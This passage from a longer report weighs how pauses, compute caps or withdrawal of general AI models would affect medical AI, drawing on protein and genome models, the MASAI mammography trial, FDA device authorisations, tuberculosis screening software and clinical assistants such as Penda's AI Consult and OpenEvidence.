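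The team designed proteins to bind five targets involved in cancer or immunity (EGFR, PDGFRβ, PD-L1, CTLA-4 and CD45) and tested them in the laboratory. Depending on the target, 36% to 88% of the small minibinders and 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibody fragments attached to it. Some bound very tightly. The best minibinder for CTLA-4 had a dissociation constant of 0.068 nanomolar, the concentration at which half the target molecules would be occupied. A design for PD-L1, which some tumours use to switch off immune cells, restored signalling in T cells about as well as approved antibodies do.

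These are strong results for a search that took days. Biohub says developing a preclinical candidate normally takes three to four years. But binding is an early step, and at least some of the targets were well understood, since doctors already use drugs against PD-L1. The tests do not show how the designs would behave in patients or how well the method would work on a poorly understood target.

Biohub also used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures for a public atlas of proteins, and a general-purpose model helped make the atlas searchable. The team broke ESMC's internal representations down into 16,384 features, each of which responds to a recurring pattern in proteins. AI agents then studied annotated proteins and wrote a plain-English description of each feature. Yoo's diagram of the process labels several of the agents as GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship. ESMC had learned the features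 without GPT-5, but biologists would have found them much harder to interpret without its help.

### Evo 2 and human gene variants

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with Stanford University, the chipmaker NVIDIA and others. Its largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, fungi, animals and other organisms. It can process a million letters at once, which helps because a stretch of DNA may control a gene far away.

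Doctors who sequence a patient's genome often find variants that nobody has linked to a disease or cleared of one. To assess a variant, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, compare how probable the model finds the DNA with and without the change:

score = log p(variant sequence) − log p(reference sequence).

A strongly negative score means the change breaks a pattern that evolution has tended to preserve, so it is more likely to be harmful. Evo 2's training data included only one human genome, the standard reference, and no information about disease. The model relies on what has and hasn't varied between species.

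Brixi and colleagues tested the scores on ClinVar, a public database of variants that specialists have classified as harmful or benign. On 14,319 single-letter changes within protein-coding DNA, Evo 2 came fourth, behind AlphaMissense, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, and two other biological models. Evo 2 beat every model in the comparison on insertions and deletions in coding DNA and on variants outside coding DNA, both areas where those three systems are weak or can't be used at all. Laboratories often leave variants outside coding DNA out of their reports because they are hard to interpret.

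The team also trained a small classifier on Evo 2's internal representations to identify damaging variants of BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. The training data came from an experiment that had measured the effects of thousands of BRCA1 variants. On 779 variants held out for testing, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95, which means it rates a randomly chosen damaging variant as worse than a randomly chosen non-damaging one 95% of the time. Few genes have been measured this thoroughly, so the result probably overstates the accuracy a clinic could expect for most genes.

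Evo 2 can generate DNA as well as evaluate it. In one experiment, it proposed sequences 128 letters at a time, and two specialised models predicted which stretches would be open in a mouse cell and which would be packed away where the cell's machinery can't read them. The program kept the best proposals and extended them. The team used this method to spell "EVO2" in Morse code as a pattern of open and closed DNA. Replacing Evo 2 with a source of random letters gave worse designs. In the preprint, these patterns were only predicted by the two models, but *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version in *Nature*, reports that experiments have since validated designs of this kind.

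### How much computation they take

For models of this type, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the units the model reads. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust it. A token in Evo 2 is one DNA letter, so

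C ≈ 6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is also the figure that Brixi and colleagues give. It is about 750 times the estimate for one AlphaFold 2 training run, but less than a two-hundredth of Grok 4's.

The same rule gives 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest ESMC model, close to the 2.37 × 10²³ that EvolutionaryScale reports. For ESM3, Brixi and colleagues list 98 billion parameters, 771 billion tokens and 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than twice what the rule predicts, perhaps because ESM3 was trained on the same data more than once. All three models exceed the 10²³ threshold at which the US order mentioned earlier required developers to report biological models.

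Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised protein models, a group that includes AlphaFold. It also finds that growth in training compute slowed in both groups, around May 2021 for the language models and May 2022 for the specialised models. Since then, compute for the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier language models.

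The slowdown is less certain than those dates suggest. The trend for language models is based on 18 systems, recent growth could plausibly be anywhere from 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and the data do not rule out a steady trend. The gap with frontier AI is clearer. In its 2026 survey of 1,196 biological models, Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs specific to biology are about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier AI.

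### Whether larger models still do better

Epoch AI leans towards the view that biologists spend little on compute because more wouldn't help, rather than because they can't afford more. It judges that the amount and quality of data limit biological AI more than computation does.

ESMC is the best evidence on the other side. The accuracy of the amino acid contacts read out of the model rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² = 0.99), with no sign of levelling off at 6 billion parameters. ESMFold2 also predicted structures better when it used ESMC models that had received more training. EvolutionaryScale's description of these returns as non-diminishing is generous, because each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much compute as the one before.

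ESM-2, the previous generation, leveled off as it got larger, which Yoo attributes to its training set of only about 50 million sequences. Trained on far more data, an ESMC model with 600 million parameters came close to the performance of the ESM-2 model with 15 billion. Better training methods may account for some of that gain, but it is hard to explain without the extra data. Making a protein model larger seems to help only when there are enough new sequences to train it on.

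The evidence from DNA is weaker. By the rule above, the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 took about 24 times as much compute as the 7-billion version. It was better at completing genes and more sensitive to damage in some small RNA molecules. On coding variants in ClinVar, however, the two came fourth and fifth, behind ESM-1b, a much smaller and older protein model. The developers have since released a 20-billion-parameter version. According to their code repository, *Evo 2*, it performs as well as the 40-billion version and runs twice as fast. The choice of training data also mattered. When the team trained on whole genomes of complex organisms, which are mostly non-coding, the model did poorly on later tasks, so they gave more weight to DNA in and around genes.

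Some protein properties may be hard to learn from sequences, whatever the model's size. *When Does Structure Help?* (2026) compares how well simple classifiers predict protein properties from the representations of ESM-2 and AlphaFold 2. ESM-2 was better for predicting how strongly proteins bind and how flexible they are. For allostery, in which a molecule attaches to one part of a protein and changes how another part behaves, only AlphaFold 2 did better than chance. Nobody has shown that a larger sequence model would close that gap.

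Both sides are probably right, but about different kinds of data. Raw sequences are still plentiful. Biohub's atlas covers 6.8 billion of them, more than twice as many as ESMC was trained on, though many will be closely related to ones in its training data. The next few rounds of scaling should therefore improve structure predictions. Measurements of what a drug does in a cell or a patient are much scarcer, and more compute cannot replace them.

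### What the three halts would do

A halt on larger general models would barely affect this work. ESMC and Evo 2 learned from biological sequences rather than human text, unlike some models of cells, which developers adapted from general language models. General models are not about to overtake these specialized models either. *Calpha* (2026) describes a general-purpose language model that predicts protein structures, but in November 2026 that model still performed worse than the original ESMFold, released in 2022, on two of three test sets.

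If work on scaling general-purpose models stopped, the field would lose some of the expertise it borrows from that work. Evo 2's developers trained it on short sequences before long ones because that had worked for general language models. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was a core contributor, though the preprint lists him as an independent researcher. However, some of the engineers who had worked on general scaling might move into biology.

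A cap on all large training runs is a bigger threat, though not an immediate one. Evo 2 used about 1/440 of the 10²⁷ FLOP that Aguirre proposes as a cap. If the largest biological runs grew 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's level in early 2025, they would reach the cap in late 2029, or between 2028 and 2033 across Epoch AI's range of growth rates. They may well take longer, since no run in Epoch AI's 2026 survey was much larger than Evo 2's. But if regulators lowered the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be only four or five times Evo 2's compute, which leaves room for little more than a year of 3.7-fold growth from Evo 2's level.

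Such a limit would affect many more groups than the few laboratories that train the largest models. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those started from ESM-2. Smaller groups could keep adapting the models they have, but they would stop getting stronger ones to build on. How much that would harm medicine depends on whether developers run out of data before they reach the limit. If they do, the limit would forbid training runs that nobody had much reason to attempt. Legislators could avoid the problem by exempting models trained only on biological data, if they accepted the security risks of larger biological models.

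If governments withdrew existing general models, ESMFold2 and Evo 2 would keep working because both are open and laboratories can run them on their own machines. The atlas already contains the descriptions that GPT-5 helped write. Biohub would need another way to describe the features of its next model, perhaps a smaller language model or a great deal of work by biologists.

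## Breast-cancer screening and other single-purpose medical AI

Protein and genome models help researchers, but most of the benefit to patients is still to come. Software that reads medical images is already part of ordinary care. Most of it does one narrow task, such as checking a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for signs of cancer. A large randomised trial has tested how well such software works in breast screening.

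### How MASAI decided who reads a mammogram

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. This takes a lot of time and still misses many cancers. Double reading detected only about 70% of cancers in Germany between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

The Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second radiologist. The software, Transpara from ScreenPoint Medical, is a convolutional neural network, which passes small pattern detectors over an image and combines their results, layer by layer, into larger patterns. It scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the software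 never cleared a woman by itself.

If two radiologists read a fraction s of the examinations and one reads the rest, the average examination takes 1 + s readings instead of 2. The workload therefore falls by

1 − (1 + s)/2 = (1 − s)/2.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the actual reduction as 44%, so s, the share of examinations that still had two readers, was about 0.12.

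### What the trial found

MASAI enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned half of them to AI-supported screening and half to standard double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, which could have affected how carefully they read the mammograms.

The researchers published their results in three stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes the first, a safety check on 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported on the whole trial, in which AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers.

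The final results came in January 2026 and covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Interval cancers are the best short-term measure of what screening misses. The table takes the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

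| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

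The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become much more common when most mammograms had only one human reader. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore stayed within the accepted limit, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

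The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It would still have been 78% if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have turned up at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

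The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers found with AI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, although some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. The next screening round should provide better evidence, because the AI group should have fewer cancers then if the software found them early. It will take much longer to establish whether fewer women die.

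Even so, this is unusually good evidence for medical AI. In early 2026 MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. At a minimum, the software saved nearly half of the radiologists' reading time without increasing false alarms.

### The FDA's list of AI devices

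The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 entries on its list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices as of the September 4, 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a consultancy. The FDA authorised 335 of them in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. About 76% of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 are for radiology, and the share was almost the same in the first half of 2026.

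Few of these devices have evidence like MASAI's. About 97% reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices that found references to a randomised trial for only 1.6% and reports of patient outcomes for fewer than 1%. Makers recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly because of software faults. The length of the list therefore shows that specialised medical AI is easy to sell, but it is a poor measure of how much good the devices do.

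Almost none of these devices uses a general language model. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) examined 1,016 authorisations and found no language models. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had still not authorised any device enabled by generative AI, which produces text or images.

UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, appears to be an exception. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and its maker says it uses large language models to talk to patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that the app calculates doses from a plan set by the patient's doctor. Any later update must keep the dosing deterministic, so that the same readings always produce the same dose. The law firm Steptoe says the language model only handles the conversation. That model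 may well be a general one, because press coverage in 2024 named GPT-4 and Google models. However, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the FDA's public record doesn't identify any model. The spokesperson's statement makes sense if the FDA looks only at the part of the app that sets the dose.

But the list understates how much medicine uses general AI. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most companies with generative tools concentrate on uses that don't trigger device rules, such as administrative work. Those products can spread through hospitals without appearing on the list, and so can the chatbots that doctors consult.

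### Foundation models for medical images

Developers of imaging software used to train a separate network for each finding. Some now train one large network on many medical images and adapt it to many findings. In January 2026 the FDA cleared an Aidoc system that checks abdominal CT scans for urgent problems so that radiologists can read the worst cases first. The system covers 14 conditions and is built on CARE, a foundation model that Aidoc developed itself, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026). For the 11 new conditions, Aidoc reports an average sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98%, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*.

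In September 2026 the FDA also cleared a DeepHealth tool that looks for lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities on chest X-rays. DeepHealth trained the underlying model on chest X-rays. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, quotes the company's technology chief calling the model "broadly trained", but it is broad only in comparison with a detector for a single disease. A frontier model could also discuss the X-ray or translate a letter, but DeepHealth's cleared product only marks abnormalities.

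The distinction between single-purpose and general-purpose AI is less clear for software that writes. The FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Cognita's chest X-ray model in March 2026 and to Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports that November. This status brings faster review but is not permission to sell. Developers often build such systems by connecting an image network to an existing language model, so they don't have to train a new one from scratch. If Cognita or Harrison.ai did so, its product depends on general-purpose AI in a way that Transpara does not.

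The FDA seems to expect more companies to build medical devices on other developers' models. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that one proposal would let a model's developer give the FDA confidential information about the model, which device makers could then rely on. This would mainly help companies that build on someone else's model.

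### Tuberculosis screening without a radiologist

In Sweden, breast-screening software saves radiologists' time. Many poorer countries have high rates of tuberculosis but too few radiologists to read chest X-rays. Programs such as CAD4TB and qXR score each X-ray for signs of the disease, and health workers send people with high scores for a laboratory test of their sputum.

Since 2021, World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations have allowed software to replace human readers of chest X-rays when programmes screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. The WHO's target for such a test is a sensitivity of at least 90% (the share of people with the disease it detects) and a specificity of at least 70% (the share of people without the disease it clears). *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin and colleagues, 2021) tested five products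 on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five outperformed the local radiologists, and two met the WHO target. With sensitivity set at 90%, qXR had a specificity of 74.3% and CAD4TB 72.9%.

More than a quarter of healthy people would still need a laboratory test. That would be unacceptable in Swedish breast screening, but it is a good result in Dhaka, where the alternative is to test everybody or miss patients. The software does not need to explain its scores or have any other medical knowledge to be useful here. But a clear score means only that the X-ray shows few signs of tuberculosis, and the patient may have another condition that a radiologist would have noticed.

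### General models on the same images

A general model that accepts images could, in principle, avoid this problem. It could look for anything unusual, compare the image with the patient's records and answer the doctor's questions. This would be very useful if the model were also as accurate as specialised software.

*Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?* (Li et al., 2025) tested GPT-5 by asking it questions about mammograms from public collections. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than specialised systems and human experts, with a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 52.3%. A screening programme with that specificity would call back almost half of all healthy women. The gap between these results and those of the MASAI trial is very large, although the figures are not directly comparable, because the public collections contain many more cancers than a screening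 clinic sees and MASAI measured software and radiologists together.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and general models have improved greatly since its release, so the result is a poor guide to how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could read mammograms, let alone their successors.

However, AI may have little room left to improve on this task. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did not improve on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The newer version's AUROC was 0.928, and three other systems tested on Norwegian data scored between 0.921 and 0.928. The paper says these similar scores may indicate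 that accuracy has reached a plateau.

If so, the most likely reason is that some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram or had not yet formed, so no model could find them. The four systems might also share a weakness that a different kind of model would not have. But nearly half of the interval cancers already had the top score, even though radiologists had cleared the women. Getting radiologists and software to work together better could save more lives than a stronger network. Recalling every woman with the top score would cause far too many false alarms, however, because only a small minority of them have cancer.

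General models are probably more useful where specialised software is weakest, such as for rare diseases for which nobody can collect thousands of labelled scans, or for questions that depend on the patient's history as well as the image.

### What a halt would change

A halt on larger general models would not affect Transpara or the tuberculosis programs as they are now. MASAI finished enrolling women on December 7, 2022, one week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results don't depend on the general models released since. Developers could still improve such software with more images and better trials. Patients would lose any benefit that larger general models might have added, which seems small for mammograms and is hard to estimate for rarer conditions.

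A cap on all large training runs would not get in the way either. As a generous illustration, suppose a developer trains a network on 10 million full-size mammograms and goes through the whole collection 100 times. A standard image network needs around 10¹² operations to process one such picture, and training takes about three times as many, so the total is

10⁷ × 100 × 3 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

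That is about the same as one AlphaFold 2 run, and less than 1/300,000 of Aguirre's proposed cap. Foundation models for CT scans could need far more, since each scan contains hundreds of images, but they could grow a great deal before reaching the cap.

If governments withdrew existing general models, nearly all of the 1,614 listed devices would probably keep working. UpDoc might have to replace its conversation with a form, but its dosing rules would be unaffected. Report-writing software that contains a general language model would be more affected, because its maker would have to test the product again with a replacement model and might need new permission to sell it. A loosely worded law could also cover specialised imaging software, as it could AlphaFold 3, because Aidoc and DeepHealth both advertise their products as built on foundation models.

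## Clinical assistants built on general language models

Almost no device on the FDA's list contains a language model, yet more than 80% of physicians now use AI tools in their practice, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). Many of these tools are assistants that answer doctors' questions, check their decisions or write up their notes. An assistant has to handle any complaint a patient brings in and anything a busy clinician types about it, so developers usually start from a general-purpose model. This makes assistants the hardest case so far for the campaigners' claim.

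### How AI Consult works

A typical assistant combines a general language model with three things that its developer can change without training a model. Written instructions, called a prompt, specify the model's role and the guidelines it should follow. The software gives the model relevant facts from the patient's record or from medical literature it has searched. Finally, rules determine when the model runs and whether its answer interrupts the clinician.

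Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested such an assistant more thoroughly than almost anyone else. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year instead of a medical degree. The assistant, AI Consult, is part of Penda's electronic record system. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the model the record so far, a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines, information about Penda's clinics, and examples of good responses (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

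The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green shows a tick. Yellow shows a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision. In one visit, a red alert led an officer to remove an antibiotic that the patient did not need.

AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 flagship, without medical fine-tuning, and Penda could switch to another model at any time. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for speed. Advice is useless once the officer has moved on, and models that reason at length before answering were too slow. Penda eventually cut the average response time to under three seconds.

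The rules about interrupting took a lot of trial and error. An earlier version waited for officers to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Red alerts also appeared too often at first, because the model's standard for medical histories was higher than a busy clinic could meet. Penda fixed this by rewriting the prompt.

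Before it used any AI, Penda had a narrower system. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its records to remind officers what to do for some common conditions. Within a year, alongside other quality work, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, a bigger change than any achieved with AI Consult since. But the decision trees covered few conditions, and officers still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and planning treatment. Penda turned to a general model because nobody could write a rule for every situation.

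### Fewer errors, but no clear gain for patients

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

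The study also gives the number of visits needed to prevent one error: 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. Together with the relative reductions, these show how common errors were without the tool:

error rate = (1 / visits per error prevented) / relative reduction.

Without AI Consult, about 35% of visits had diagnostic errors and 57% had treatment errors. With it, the rates were about 29% and 49%, so most of the errors remained.

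These rates depend heavily on the reviewers. When two doctors reviewed the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only a little more often than they would have by chance. They also judged only the written record. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

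How Penda introduced the tool made a large difference. In the first month, officers received training but no further encouragement, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was similar for clinicians without AI Consult, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then made the software faster, adjusted the prompt, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, and told officers how they compared with their peers. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors tripled, although Penda had not switched to a better model.

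A separate randomised trial, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. It enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025 and again used GPT-4o. *Nature Medicine* published the results on June 26, 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

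The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

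The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. About 98% of patients in each group did well, and many probably had infections that would have cleared up whatever the officer decided. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

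Clinicians' work did seem to improve, as experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher in the AI group. But the trial found no difference in several decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics or whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure. This adds to the suspicion that the notes improved more than the care.

Rare cases could still matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and, with AI Consult's help, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. The trial was too small to give a good estimate of how often this happens. The model cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents the AI group saved on antibiotics, although this leaves out the cost of the software and staff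 around it.

### Conversations with patients and notes for doctors

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about symptoms, kept a running list of possible diagnoses, and chose questions to narrow the list. It then told the patient what might be wrong, and the doctor received a summary.

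A physician watched every conversation AMIE had with patients and never had to stop one. Researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and better value for money.

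It is hard to tell from this study how AMIE compares with a doctor working alone. The doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient, which may have influenced the diagnoses the researchers later used as the right answers. On the other hand, only the doctors could examine the patients. The study had no control group, and it excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

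Google fine-tuned the first version of AMIE, described in 2024, on medical conversations. The later version in Boston used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, with detailed instructions and no medical fine-tuning.

AI note-taking is a more modest use and already common. The software, often called an ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX, a rival called Nabla, or neither. News outlets such as HealthDay (2025) reported a saving of nearly 10% of paperwork time, but only Nabla reduced note-writing time significantly. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* cautions that this was a short study at one centre.

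UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second trial, in Wisconsin, which gave a scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves. The clinicians became less exhausted, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, Consultant360 reports. A larger comparison from Mass General Brigham again suggests that the benefit depends on how often clinicians use a scribe. Those who used one in more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time, but only 32% used it that often. The software may suit these heavy users best, so others might not save as much time. Even heavy users may not do less work in the evenings, because time spent on records outside working hours did not differ significantly between users and non-users.

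### OpenEvidence and ChatGPT

OpenEvidence has more documented use than any of these. It is a chatbot for clinicians that searches the medical literature and answers with references. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises an October 2026 *JAMA* study of its use. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 American clinicians sent it about 271 million questions, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* gives the company's latest figures as more than 40 million questions from 1.12 million clinicians in 30 days, as of September 2026. In December 2025 the company counted about 18 million consultations.

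About a third of doctors' questions concern treatment, and fewer than one in seven concern diagnosis. Between 35% and 88% fall outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the *JAMA* study, points out that doctors are least able to spot a wrong answer outside their own field, and that most published tests concern diagnosis or exam questions. Three of the *JAMA* study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or their effect on patients.

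Far more people ask general chatbots directly. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that over 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health. It also introduced a version for hospitals that month. But a model that can identify an illness may not help patients do so. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of fictional medical cases. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who discussed the case with the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group without them. They often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. For now, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji,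 MD, SFHM* advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care.

### Whether a medical model would do as well

Doctors would not need general models if a specialised medical model could do all this. In 2023 Google fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, researchers at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and asked each question several times with the options in a different order. But GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models, so the two scores don't show how much medical fine-tuning improved Med-PaLM 2.

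In 2024, Jeong, Garg and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing medical language models against the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. The medical model did better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest. Some earlier claims of progress probably came from prompts that suited the medical model. The study was close to a true ablation, but it covered only open models of that time and mostly exam-style questions.

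Connecting a model to medical literature seemed to make it more useful. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), doctors compared OpenEvidence and another research tool with general chatbots. One reviewer complained that the chatbots made up so much that every answer needed checking. General chatbots can now search the web, which has removed part of the research tools' advantage.

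In December 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) restarted the argument. It tested three general models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the assistant of a reference work that many doctors use. On MedQA, GPT-5 scored 96.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models in June 2026, and the general models still did better.

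Critics mainly objected that the questions were public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training, and that AI models graded some of the answers, which may have favoured answers from similar models. In the peer-review file of *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, one reviewer wrote that the study had fundamental flaws. In response, the researchers added 100 real questions from doctors and had 12 doctors grade the answers without knowing their source. The general models again outperformed the clinical tools.

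OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software for a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reached the opposite conclusion. In this study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, again without knowing the source. The table shows how often each system won on accuracy, minus how often it lost.

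| System | Wins minus losses on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

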